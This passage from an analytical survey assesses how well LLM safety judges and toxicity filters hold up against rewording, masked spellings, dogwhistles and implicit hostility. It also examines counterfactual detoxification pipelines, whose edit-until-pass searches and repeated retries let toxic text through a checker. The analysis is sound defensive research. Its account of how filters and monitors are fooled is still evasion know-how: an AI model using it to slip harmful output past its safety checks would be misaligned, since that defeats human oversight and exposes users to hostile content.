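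The middle columns show the false negative rate, the share of the 50 unsafe answers that the judge classified as safe. The last column shows the false positive rate for the originals and the stories.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story | False positives, original → story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
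| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.18 |

HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe answers in their original form and 18 when they were reworded to read like stories. That difference is unlikely to be chance. Llama Guard's misses fell from two to one, a change too small to mean much.

The three judges that missed more unsafe stories also raised fewer false alarms. The story style seems to have made them more lenient towards everything, much as a different threshold would. A developer could partly correct for that by setting a separate threshold for stories, if the filter could reliably recognise them. Llama Guard instead became slightly stricter.

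Llama Guard 8B looks much more consistent here than in the paraphrase test. Eiras and colleagues reworded each answer only once per style, so repeated attempts couldn't raise their figures. The material also differs. An answer that explains how to do something dangerous still contains the explanation when rewritten as a story, whereas the tone of a short hostile remark may depend on a few words.

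Eiras and colleagues also tested answers deliberately altered to mislead the judge, and in the worst case a judge classified every unsafe answer as safe.

Newer guards may be less sensitive to ordinary rewording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that supervise AI agents as they carry out tasks. It reworded the instructions in six ways in English and compared the changes in verdicts with a placebo condition, which measures how often verdicts change anyway. Rewording had almost no effect beyond that noise. The share of harmful cases caught fell only for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with terse wording, by 1.3 percentage points.

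False positive rates changed somewhat more. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. Larger changes in wording mostly caused no more flips than small ones. A placebo condition would have made the flip rates in *Guarding the Meaning* easier to interpret. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because instructions to an agent are very different from remarks about minority groups.

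*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a model and the monitors in front of it on users' requests, varying the wording in natural ways while keeping the intent of each request fixed. The monitors treated explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they were weakest on the requests the model was most likely to fulfil, even though nobody was trying to fool them. A filter adds less protection than its overall accuracy suggests if most of what it catches is material the model would have refused to produce anyway.

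### Judges on unfamiliar models and topics

Real filters also face answers from new models, about new subjects, in response to unusual prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under all of these changes at once. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five ways of prompting the models, including asking directly. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful.

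Four judges then labelled a balanced selection of 2,746 answers, on which random guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and about 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

Moving the threshold wouldn't help much. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer as more harmful than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. A perfect judge would get 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers.

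These results are worse than a filter would normally achieve, because of how the researchers chose the answers. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so people rated only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Most were harmless. (The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but swaps their percentages.) One judge had therefore already misclassified every harmless answer in the test, and similar judges would probably find them hard too. This selection also left out easy refusals, which make up most of the output in such experiments.

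The study also can't measure how often harmful answers get past every judge, because its selection left out answers that the other judge called safe. The human raters assessed whether the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a different definition of harm could disagree with them without misreading the answer.

The finding on agreement between judges is more useful for anyone designing a filter. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, the study measures their agreement as

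S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, S is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Adding a fourth guard model to three similar ones may therefore improve accuracy only slightly.

Combining different kinds of check looks more promising. When Cunningham and colleagues compared errors on about 7,000 attempts to get past their filters, the judgments of a probe inside the model and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also let through fewer harmful answers than either one alone. But the probe reads one model's internal numbers, so developers have to train a new probe for each model they want to protect.

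## Coded, misspelled and implicit wording used to evade filters

Rewording can change a filter's output by accident, but some writers choose their words to evade the filter. They may alter the spelling of a word that the filter would otherwise detect, or use a coded term whose hostile meaning it may miss. They may also imply hostility using familiar words in their usual senses, so detecting it requires inferring what the writer means.

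### Altered spelling

When a writer replaces a letter of a swear word with a symbol, people can still read it easily, but the classifier may receive it as several unfamiliar tokens. A word list also misses it unless someone has added that spelling. Many people mask swear words to be polite, so a masked word doesn't prove that the writer wanted to fool a filter.

Khondaker and colleagues tested how three detoxifiers handle such words. They wrote 15 texts with partly masked words and read the rewrites themselves. They also generated 5,000 short sentences, each built around one altered toxic word, and had two classifiers score those rewrites:

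| Detoxifier | Acceptable rewrites of the 15 texts | Passed by classifier 1 | Passed by classifier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART trained on *ParaDetox* | 2 | 93.32% | 84.88% |
| BART trained on DetoxLLM's data | 8 | 96.86% | 95.10% |
| DetoxLLM | 12 | 97.21% | 96.22% |

The weakest model succeeded on 2 of the 15 texts (13%) but scored 93% on the automatic test. For the 15 texts, a rewrite had to be non-toxic and keep the meaning, while the classifiers in the automatic test checked only for toxicity. The sentences in the automatic test were also simpler, with one toxic word in a fixed template.

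The biggest problem is that the detoxifier and the classifier may both fail to recognise altered words. The detoxifier then leaves a masked insult in place, and the classifier passes the text.

Figures from Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, suggest how large this effect could be. They tested a detector from the *ParaDetox* project, which is probably the classifier behind the 93% figure. It correctly labelled 52.63% of comments with masked words. If half the comments were toxic, as the results suggest, then

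accuracy = (share of toxic comments caught + share of harmless comments passed) / 2

If the detector passed every harmless comment, it also passed about 95% of the toxic ones. A detoxifier that changed nothing could then score about 95%, slightly more than the weakest model's 93%. This is a rough estimate, because Kang and colleagues used different texts, but it shows that a score of 93% is little evidence that a model removes toxicity.

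The human test is more informative, though small. Chance could explain the gap between 8 and 12 acceptable rewrites, but not the gap between 2 and 12. The judges had also developed two of the three models.

### A detector that keeps learning

Kang and colleagues altered comments from Jigsaw's collection in nine ways. Seven changed the words themselves, mostly through their spelling, and two added text around the comment. Nine existing detectors had average accuracies between 54.65% and 64.73% on the altered comments. Perspective did best at 64.73%, down from about 87% on the original comments. OpenAI's moderation service scored 84.47% and 81.14% on the comments with added text, but only 50.78% to 66.15% when the words themselves changed.

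Retraining a detector on one kind of alteration worked for that kind but often left it close to guessing on the others. A detector therefore has to learn new kinds as they appear without forgetting the old ones. ContiGuard does this by adding three things to a small BERT classifier:

- **Notes from a language model:** the language model suggests what the altered comment originally meant and points out signs of toxicity. The classifier combines the comment's features x with the features a of these notes as (x + w·a) / (1 + w). The weight w depends on how much the two differ.
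- **Feature selection:** training strengthens the internal features that help separate toxic from harmless text. It resets those that push the classifier towards both labels at once.
- **Memory:** the classifier keeps a few examples of earlier alterations, and training encourages it to represent them as it did before.

After training on all nine kinds of alteration in sequence, ContiGuard averaged 86.47%. Part of its advantage over Perspective comes from having trained on the same kinds of alteration as the test. A plain classifier trained on the same nine kinds is a fairer comparison, and it reached 78.26% when trained on them in sequence and 85.88% when trained on all of them at once.

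Removing the language model's notes reduced accuracy the most, to 81.97%, compared with 84.67% without the memory examples and 85.71% without feature selection. Much of the benefit may therefore come from working out what the writer meant before judging the text.

ContiGuard also did better than the previous best detector on NoisyHate, a collection of altered comments that people had actually posted. This is stronger evidence that it would work in practice, although NoisyHate's alterations are milder. A version that runs without the language model checked about 220 comments per second. On the main test, ContiGuard mislabelled about one comment in seven.

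### Coded words

Correcting misspellings doesn't help a filter catch dogwhistles, which are correctly spelled expressions with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning for a smaller group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) includes a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, mostly from American politics. Some are harmless, such as "wonder-working power", which signals to those who recognise it that the speaker is an evangelical Christian. Others stand for the name of a group the speaker wants to attack, and the ordinary meaning lets the speaker deny referring to that group.

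Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how the classifier Perspective scores coded terms. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, such as one that calls all members of a group dishonest, and inserted a standard name, a slur or a coded term for Black, Jewish or transgender people. This gave 7,665 sentences. For all three groups, sentences with coded terms had the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

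Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than the same sentences with neutral group names, although the N-word nearly always raised the score. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised many of the other slurs as references to groups. If so, much of the score for a hateful sentence came from the group's name. That would also help explain why Perspective flagged harmless HateCheck sentences that mention Muslims. The gap between group names and coded terms could therefore arise because Perspective both reacts too strongly to the names and recognises too few of the codes.

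A low toxicity score for a coded term may accurately predict how readers would react, since most of them don't know the coded meaning. If the people who label the training data don't know it either, collecting more labels from them won't help the classifier recognize it.

Large language models can learn some coded meanings from their training text. When Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the meanings of dogwhistles, it gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers. The share rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined dogwhistles and hinted that the term had a secret meaning. GPT-3 did better on terms from mainstream politics (56.0% across all prompts) than on internet slang (29.4%). GPT-4 correctly identified both the term and its meaning in two of five real examples. Newer models may recognize many more of these terms.

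Even a model that can recognize every coded term has to determine whether a particular writer intends the coded meaning. The models in these tests were prompted to look for one, but a filter gets no such hint. If 100 of a hypothetical 10,000 posts containing a phrase use it as a code, blocking the phrase would also remove 9,900 harmless posts.

Glossaries also go out of date. In 1988, an American presidential campaign advertisement featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, and appealed to racial fears without mentioning race. Critics soon exposed the appeal, and the name stopped working as a code. In Congress, the speakers who mentioned Horton were at first extremely conservative on average, but those who mentioned him later were much more liberal. A filter with an old glossary might therefore flag people criticising the advertisement.

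Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest training classifiers on examples of insiders using coded terms in context. Better detection also carries a risk, because people under censorship and persecuted minorities use coded language to protect themselves.

### Implicit statements

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that five classifiers missed 58% to 97% of the GPT-3.5-turbo responses that people had judged toxic. To try to improve detection, the researchers trained a small RoBERTa classifier on about 4,000 toxic responses from language models and on BAD, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

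Retraining greatly increased the share of toxic responses that the classifier caught, which is the only measure reported. A classifier trained only on BAD caught 35.91% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic responses, and the retrained one caught 82.32%. Performance on BAD itself rose slightly, from 75.15% to 78.16%. The improvement also carried over to a second language model whose toxic responses were harder to detect. A classifier retrained without any examples from that model still caught 71.58% of them.

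The false positive rate is missing. A classifier that called every response toxic would catch 100% of the toxic ones, but it would wrongly flag the roughly 43% of GPT-3.5-turbo's responses that people had judged non-toxic. If the 4,000 added examples were all toxic, as the description suggests, the classifier could also have learned to treat a language model's typical style as a sign of toxicity. Testing it on the non-toxic responses would show how much of the improvement was real.

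Explaining the implied meaning may also help. When Wen and colleagues added their own analysis of difficult examples to the prompt of Davinci003, an older language model and one of the five classifiers, it labelled those examples correctly. This is consistent with ContiGuard's results, although here people had already worked out the implied meaning.

### Switching off vulnerable attention heads

Retraining requires examples of each new problem. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) instead tried to find and disable the parts of a classifier that cause its mistakes. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on Jigsaw's comments and on ToxiGen's mostly implicit statements, then collected texts that each classifier got wrong after small word substitutions.

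Each classifier has 144 attention heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the loss,

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic, and y is 1 if it really is toxic and 0 if not. If switching off a head lowers the loss on the altered texts, that head contributed to the mistakes.

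They compared switching off the two worst heads with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training adds small disturbances to the numbers that represent each token, while augmentation adds altered texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary texts, then on altered ones, in percent:

| Classifier | Unprotected | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
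| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.88 / 0.00 | 94.71 / 66.00 | 94.96 / 42.74 | 88.74 / 65.81 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.45 / 0.00 | 93.89 / 73.14 | 94.89 / 69.01 | 83.56 / 59.09 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.33 / 0.20 | 81.36 / 29.10 | 83.16 / 34.96 | 82.87 / 45.31 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.24 / 0.00 | 85.52 / 29.78 | 86.90 / 38.67 | 86.48 / 58.89 |

The unprotected classifiers score about zero on the altered texts because Furniturewala and Zubiaga selected texts that they got wrong.

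Most of the classifiers' mistakes on the altered Jigsaw comments were false alarms. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments used to create the altered set were toxic, and BERT got 5,026 of the altered comments wrong, so at least 4,443 of its mistakes (88%) were harmless comments that it called toxic. For RoBERTa, the figure is at least 76%. Switching off two attention heads seems to fix most of the mistakes with almost no downside, but the high scores mainly reflect fewer false alarms, which do little to stop evasion.

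The cost is also larger than it looks, because about 92% of the ordinary Jigsaw comments in the test were harmless. Switching off the heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.88 points when 90% were. Let a be the fall in the share of toxic comments it catches and b the fall in the share of harmless comments it passes. Then

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.67

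0.9a + 0.1b = 36.88

which gives a ≈ 41 and b ≈ −3. For every 100 toxic comments, RoBERTa would miss about 41 more than before. For every 100 harmless ones, it would wrongly flag about three fewer. A platform worried about hostile comments getting through should not accept that trade.

Augmentation worked best on ToxiGen, where it also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary text, but the classifiers still got 41% to 55% of the altered statements wrong. Switching off heads helped less, and the benefit ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 points for statements about Native Americans.

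Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, which has 1,024 heads. Switching off one head raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen statements by 37.3 points. The ten most vulnerable heads did not overlap with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text, so switching off vulnerable heads could have little effect on performance on ordinary text, but the researchers did not measure this.

### What theory rules out

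None of these defences comes close to catching everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes that a language model can produce any finite string of text and that a policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs. It proves that an error-free filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

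A list of banned phrases is decidable, meaning a program can enforce it perfectly, though the list may define toxicity badly. Any policy for outputs up to a fixed length is also decidable, because there are only finitely many such outputs. That doesn't make a perfect filter practical, since someone would still have to specify the right answer for each one. Amer and colleagues' examples of undecidable policies concern mathematical truth, the behaviour of programs and the effects of instructions, not toxicity. For toxicity, people would first have to agree on which texts to forbid. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a filter might rarely fail in practice even when no filter can enforce the policy perfectly.

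In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters with limited computing time. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Under that assumption, for any language model there is a second model, about as fast, that gives answers harmful by some standard, and no efficient output filter can tell those answers from the first model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

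The result shows that such a model and standard can exist, not that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions may be contrived, and note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise from the answer. Open insults are usually easy to recognise, so the theorem gives little reason to expect filters to miss them. Coded terms are harder to recognise, but usually because the filter lacks knowledge of them rather than computing time.

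Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effects of an output specify an acceptable error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. A toxicity filter would need separate error rates for altered spelling, coded terms and implicit statements, because good results on one are weak evidence of how it handles the others.

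## What a changed label proves in a counterfactual correction pipeline

Someone who wants to get a hostile post past a filter looks for a small change that makes the classifier label the post harmless. A program that edits a flagged text until its classifier labels it clean is running the same search. The program's developers mean well, but their intentions don't affect the search, and the new label is the same whether the edit was meant to correct the text or to evade the filter.

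A counterfactual is a minimally changed version of a text that a classifier labels differently from the original. A counterfactual correction pipeline is a program that accepts this version as the corrected text.

### One formula for corrections and deceptions

Counterfactuals come from research on explaining automated decisions. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a bank's program that rejects a loan application. A useful explanation might be that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. For a text x, Bhan and colleagues define the counterfactual as

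x_cf = argmin c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier, z can be any text, and c(x, z) measures how much x must change to become z. The counterfactual is therefore the smallest change to x that gets a different label.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The loan applicant might get the loan by claiming two more pets than they own, if the bank's program happens to react to that number. The same formula can also find that change. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) concludes that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent.

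Freiesleben argues that one difference remains. An adversarial example must be misclassified, so f(z) ≠ y(z), where y(z) is the true label, usually one that people have given. A counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, since some texts really are toxic and others are not, but it would have no adversarial examples. (A smaller difference is that a counterfactual has to be the closest possible change, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.)

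The true label y appears nowhere in the formula for the counterfactual. Nothing the pipeline calculates with f alone can show whether a new label marks a correction or a deception. In these invented examples, a classifier that reacts mainly to the word "idiot" would flag every text on the left and pass every text in the middle:

| Flagged text | Edited text | What the edit did |
| --- | --- | --- |
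| "You people are idiots, the shop shuts at six." | "You people are mistaken, the shop shuts at six." | Removed the toxicity |
| "You people are idiots and should not be allowed to vote." | "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote." | Hid the toxicity from the classifier |
| "My idiot printer has jammed again." | "My old printer has jammed again." | Changed a harmless text |
| "Nobody should call Northerners idiots." | "Nobody should trust Northerners." | Made a harmless text hostile |

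Telling these cases apart requires a judgment from outside the classifier. Even that may not be enough, because some inputs have no agreed true label, as Freiesleben notes. Toxicity has many such cases, and the annotators of *ToxiREX* often disagreed about whether a comment was toxic. Whoever runs the pipeline then has to decide whose judgment to use.

Freiesleben also explains why a search for the nearest input with a different label so often finds one that the classifier has mislabeled. Training examples cover a tiny part of all possible inputs, so the search is likely to end in a region with few of them. The argument concerns images, but a comment in which a program has swapped two words is probably also unlike most comments a toxicity classifier was trained on.

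*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a possible remedy proposed in research on loans, which is to recommend only changes that would improve the applicant's real prospects, not just the prediction. That requires knowing what causes people to repay loans. A detoxifier would similarly need to know what makes a text hostile to its readers, and the classifier is only a rough substitute for that knowledge.

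### How CF-Detox searches for a new label

Bhan and colleagues built CF-Detox on TIGTEC, an existing program for finding counterfactuals. A BERT classifier, or a smaller version called DistilBERT, guides the search. On ordinary texts, BERT was 94.1% accurate and DistilBERT was 90.2% accurate.

CF-Detox first uses attribution to rank the tokens. It hides a high-ranking token, and a language model suggests replacements. The program then uses beam search, which keeps several of the cheapest versions at each stage and tries further replacements in each of them. This makes it less likely to get stuck with a replacement that looked good at first. The cost of a version z is

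c(x, z) = −[p(z) − 0.3 · ½(1 − s(x, z))]

where p(z) is the guiding classifier's probability that z is non-toxic, and s(x, z) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. This simplifies to 0.15(1 − s) − p. A rewrite with a similarity of 0 therefore pays a penalty of only 0.15, which a gain of 15 percentage points in the classifier's probability would cancel out. CF-Detox's rewrites do stay close to the original, but that probably owes more to the word-by-word editing than to the penalty.

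The formula's effect on hostile meaning depends on what the classifier can detect. With the invented scores used earlier, "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote" has p = 0.69 and s = 0.9, so its cost is 0.015 − 0.69 = −0.675. Changing "allowed" to "afraid" removes the demand to deny people the vote. Suppose this lowers the similarity to 0.8 but raises p only to 0.70, because the demand had barely affected the classifier's score. The cost is then 0.03 − 0.70 = −0.67, which is slightly worse, so the search selects the version that keeps the demand.

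The last step is refinement, which tries to undo unnecessary changes. In Bhan and colleagues' example, the first rewrite replaced an obscenity with "hell" but also needlessly changed "you" to "they". CF-Detox uses integrated gradients to measure how much each replacement contributed to the new label, then repeats the search guided by those measurements. It refines only texts in which it changed at least two tokens. On DynaHate, refinement raised similarity by 1.5% to 2.0% and the measure of unchanged wording by nearly 5%.

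But the classifier also determines which changes count as necessary. If the first search had replaced "allowed" with "afraid", refinement would tend to put "allowed" back, because the replacement barely affected the score. Refinement is meant to preserve harmless content, but it can also restore hostile content this way.

### What another classifier and five people found

Bhan and colleagues tested CF-Detox on 425 texts from a blog about microaggressions, 557 from Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts, and 662 from DynaHate. A separate classifier, toxic-bert, judged the rewrites, so satisfying the guiding classifier was not enough. Each cell gives the share of rewrites that toxic-bert labelled clean, then their average similarity to the originals, in percent:

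| Program | Microaggressions | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CondBERT | 98.1 / 66.2 | 95.9 / 75.6 | 92.3 / 68.8 |
| ParaGeDi | 91.6 / 78.4 | 91.7 / 75.6 | 89.9 / 71.2 |
| MaRCo | 82.1 / 65.2 | 70.2 / 74.7 | 70.2 / 68.4 |
| CF-Detox (BERT, KernelSHAP) | 95.1 / 84.6 | 87.6 / 90.2 | 82.9 / 86.4 |

CF-Detox has the highest similarity on all three collections, while CondBERT has the most rewrites labelled clean. Keeping a hostile claim in the rewrite also raises similarity, so CF-Detox's higher scores are not purely a good thing.

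The results also give some idea of how reliable a changed label is. If CF-Detox changed the guiding classifier's label on every text, toxic-bert still flagged 203 of 1,644 apparently successful corrections as toxic, or 12%. On DynaHate, it flagged 113 of 662, or 17%. Some of those may be false alarms. But toxic-bert is also a BERT model, so it may have missed some of the same hostility as the guiding classifier.

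Five people with master's degrees in data analytics or machine learning then ranked the four programs' rewrites by toxicity, using 20 texts from each collection. Their instructions defined toxicity as "violent, aggressive or offensive language", so they could reasonably have ignored a politely worded demeaning claim. They ranked CondBERT's rewrites least toxic on DynaHate and the microaggressions, which matches toxic-bert's results.

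In the rest of the DynaHate ranking, people disagreed with the classifier. They found ParaGeDi's rewrites more toxic than those of CF-Detox and MaRCo, although toxic-bert had labelled 89.9% of ParaGeDi's rewrites clean, compared with 82.9% of CF-Detox's and 70.2% of MaRCo's. With only 20 texts, this is not strong evidence about the programs, but it does show that a separate classifier can rank them differently from people. The annotators also gave only relative ranks, so the best rewrite of a text could still have been toxic.

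Bhan and colleagues warn that someone could misuse a detoxifier to make toxic text look harmless to a classifier. They suggest checking for texts that differ from the classifier's training data, and retraining classifiers as hostile vocabulary changes. They consider running a detoxifier without human review particularly risky, since this could let harmful content spread.

They propose deleting the most toxic texts, having the program rewrite the moderately toxic ones, and giving moderators the softened versions. This would spare moderators some of the worst material in a job that can cause serious distress. But a toxicity score poorly predicts which texts a program can rewrite, since swearing is often easier to clean up than a hostile claim.

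### How often people agree that the label has changed

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) studied the same loop in *iFlip*, on tasks where the right answer is clearer than for toxicity. A language model edited a text, and a classifier checked whether the label had changed. If it hadn't, the model received feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that mattered most, and tried again. The loop stopped at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. Stopping early proved important because further editing could undo a successful change.

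With Llama 3.3 as the editor, the loop with combined feedback changed a BERT classifier's label on 100% of film reviews, compared with 92.4% for a single attempt by an older method. For the topics of news articles, the loop raised the rate from 41.6% to 97.5%, but similarity fell from 0.707 to 0.460. These rates show how often the classifier's label changed, but not whether a reader would agree that a negative review had become positive.

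Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked 90 native English speakers that question. Five language models had edited film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences to change their true labels. The participants labelled 45 edits from each model for each kind of text, and the researchers compared these labels with those from several automatic judges.

Film reviews are the closest of the three to toxicity, since the label depends on tone and has only two values. With one of the two editing methods, every judge overstated the share of successful edits for every model, by 15 to 43 percentage points. In the worst case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated about 86% of its own edits successful, while people rated only 42% successful. The paper describes the subtraction behind these gaps in the wrong order, which would put some of the judges' rates above 100%. For news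 and sentence pairs, the judges mostly understated success, missing changes that people saw.

Judge models from a different family than the editor, with no special training on the task, agreed best with people. Judges trained on the task were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts but agreed less well with people about edited ones. Even the best judges' results differed from people's by 22.78% on average, and *Truth or Twist?* concludes that a fully automatic pipeline may be inadequate. For detoxification, this suggests testing a checker on edited texts before relying on it, because high accuracy on ordinary comments may not carry over.

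### The value of a second check

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 edited texts that all pass the classifier that guided the edits, but 200 of them are still toxic. Running the same classifier again would remove none of the 200, because it always gives the same text the same score.

A second checker passes 95% of the clean texts and misses 30% of the toxic ones. It accepts 0.95 × 800 = 760 clean texts and 0.30 × 200 = 60 toxic ones, 820 in total. The toxic share falls from 20% of all texts to 7.3% of accepted texts, but the checker wrongly rejects 40 clean texts.

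This result depends on where the 30% comes from. A developer will usually have measured the miss rate on ordinary toxic texts, but these 200 have already fooled one classifier. If the second checker learned from similar data, it will miss more of them:

| Toxic texts the second checker misses | Toxic texts accepted | Total accepted | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
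| 60% | 120 | 880 | 13.6% |
| 80% | 160 | 920 | 17.4% |
| 95% | 190 | 950 | 20.0% |
| 100% | 200 | 960 | 20.8% |

If the checker misses 95% of toxic texts, it passes toxic and clean texts equally often, so it rejects 50 texts without reducing the share of toxic texts among those that pass. If it misses every toxic text, that share rises slightly, because it rejects only clean texts.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

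The table above needs the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. The 60% figure can't be used there directly, because two classifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no label always agree. Still, the study shows that buying a checker from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge, so combining the two gained little.

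A language model used as a judge may also answer differently each time, and taking a majority vote over several calls can backfire. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of candidate answers are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers on every call and rejects the other 10% on every call. It accepts some wrong answers too. For 60% of the wrong answers, this happens on three calls out of four, and for the other 40%, on only one call in twenty.

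With one call to the judge, 56.1% of the accepted answers are correct, but a majority vote over many calls lowers this to 50.0%. Voting rejects wrong answers that the judge accepts only occasionally, but it always accepts those that the judge accepts most of the time, which could well include polite stereotypes.

### How retries turn misses into passes

A pipeline can also keep the same checker and send it a new rewrite whenever the last one fails. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this search for an answer that passes from independent checks of one answer, which can make a verdict more reliable.

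Suppose that a checker misses 10% of toxic candidates, independently each time, and that a text stays toxic however the program rewrites it. The chance that at least one of n rewrites passes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 10% for one try, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The checker is no worse on the tenth try than on the first. It simply had ten chances to make a mistake, and the pipeline keeps the first rewrite that gets through.

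Correlated errors also change this result. If the checker always misses the same 10% of texts, however the program words them, and always catches the rest, only 10% get through in ten tries. If half of the texts have a 20% chance of passing on each try and the others have none, 45% get through. Correlation therefore makes retries less harmful on average, but some kinds of text then pass on the first or second try, and a limit on retries offers little protection against those.

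The calculation also assumes that the program doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose the next one. CF-Detox and iFlip use a classifier's scores to choose the next edit. If those scores come from the checker, later candidates are more likely to pass than earlier ones, whether or not they are less toxic, so 65% could be too low.

Retries have a further cost when some texts can be cleaned and others can't. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 texts can be cleaned, that each try succeeds half the time, and that the checker passes every clean rewrite. The other 200 texts are non-detoxifiable. With the same 10% miss rate, the pipeline accepts these rewrites at each try:

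| Try | Clean rewrites accepted | Toxic rewrites accepted | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 13% |
| 2 | 180 | 36 | 17% |
| 3 | 81 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 36 | 18 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 47% |
| 6 | 7 | 13 | 63% |

The easy texts are accepted early, so the later tries go mostly to texts that cannot be detoxified and can pass only if they are mislabeled. By the sixth try, most of the newly accepted rewrites are toxic. Removing the 200 non-detoxifiable texts at the start would keep the toxic share at 9% on every try.

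*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming, where language models kept writing solutions until one passed a set of tests. The models solved easy problems in a few attempts, but on the harder ones that remained, code that passed was more likely to contain hidden bugs. When the researchers penalized such bugs, further attempts soon helped less and then did more harm than good.

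### Earlier systems that learned from a classifier's score

Before CF-Detox, researchers had used counterfactual edits and repeated correction to detoxify language models. These systems changed what a model wrote in the first place, but they relied on classifiers much as CF-Detox does.

Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, wanted to stop detoxification from penalising harmless mentions of minority groups. A classifier may learn to associate a group's name with toxicity because the name often appears in abusive comments. To separate the name's own effect, they replaced one token at a time with plausible alternatives and calculated the average change in the score:

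ATE(t) = average over sentences s containing t of [f(s) − average f(s′)]

Here s′ is the same sentence with another word in place of t, and ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from research on cause and effect. In the paper's illustration, a sentence that calls people of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gives an average of 0.05, so "stupid" has an effect of 0.87. Replacing the gender gives an average of 0.88, so naming it has an effect of only 0.04. Leave-one-out makes a similar comparison within a single sentence, while CFL averages over every sentence that contains the word.

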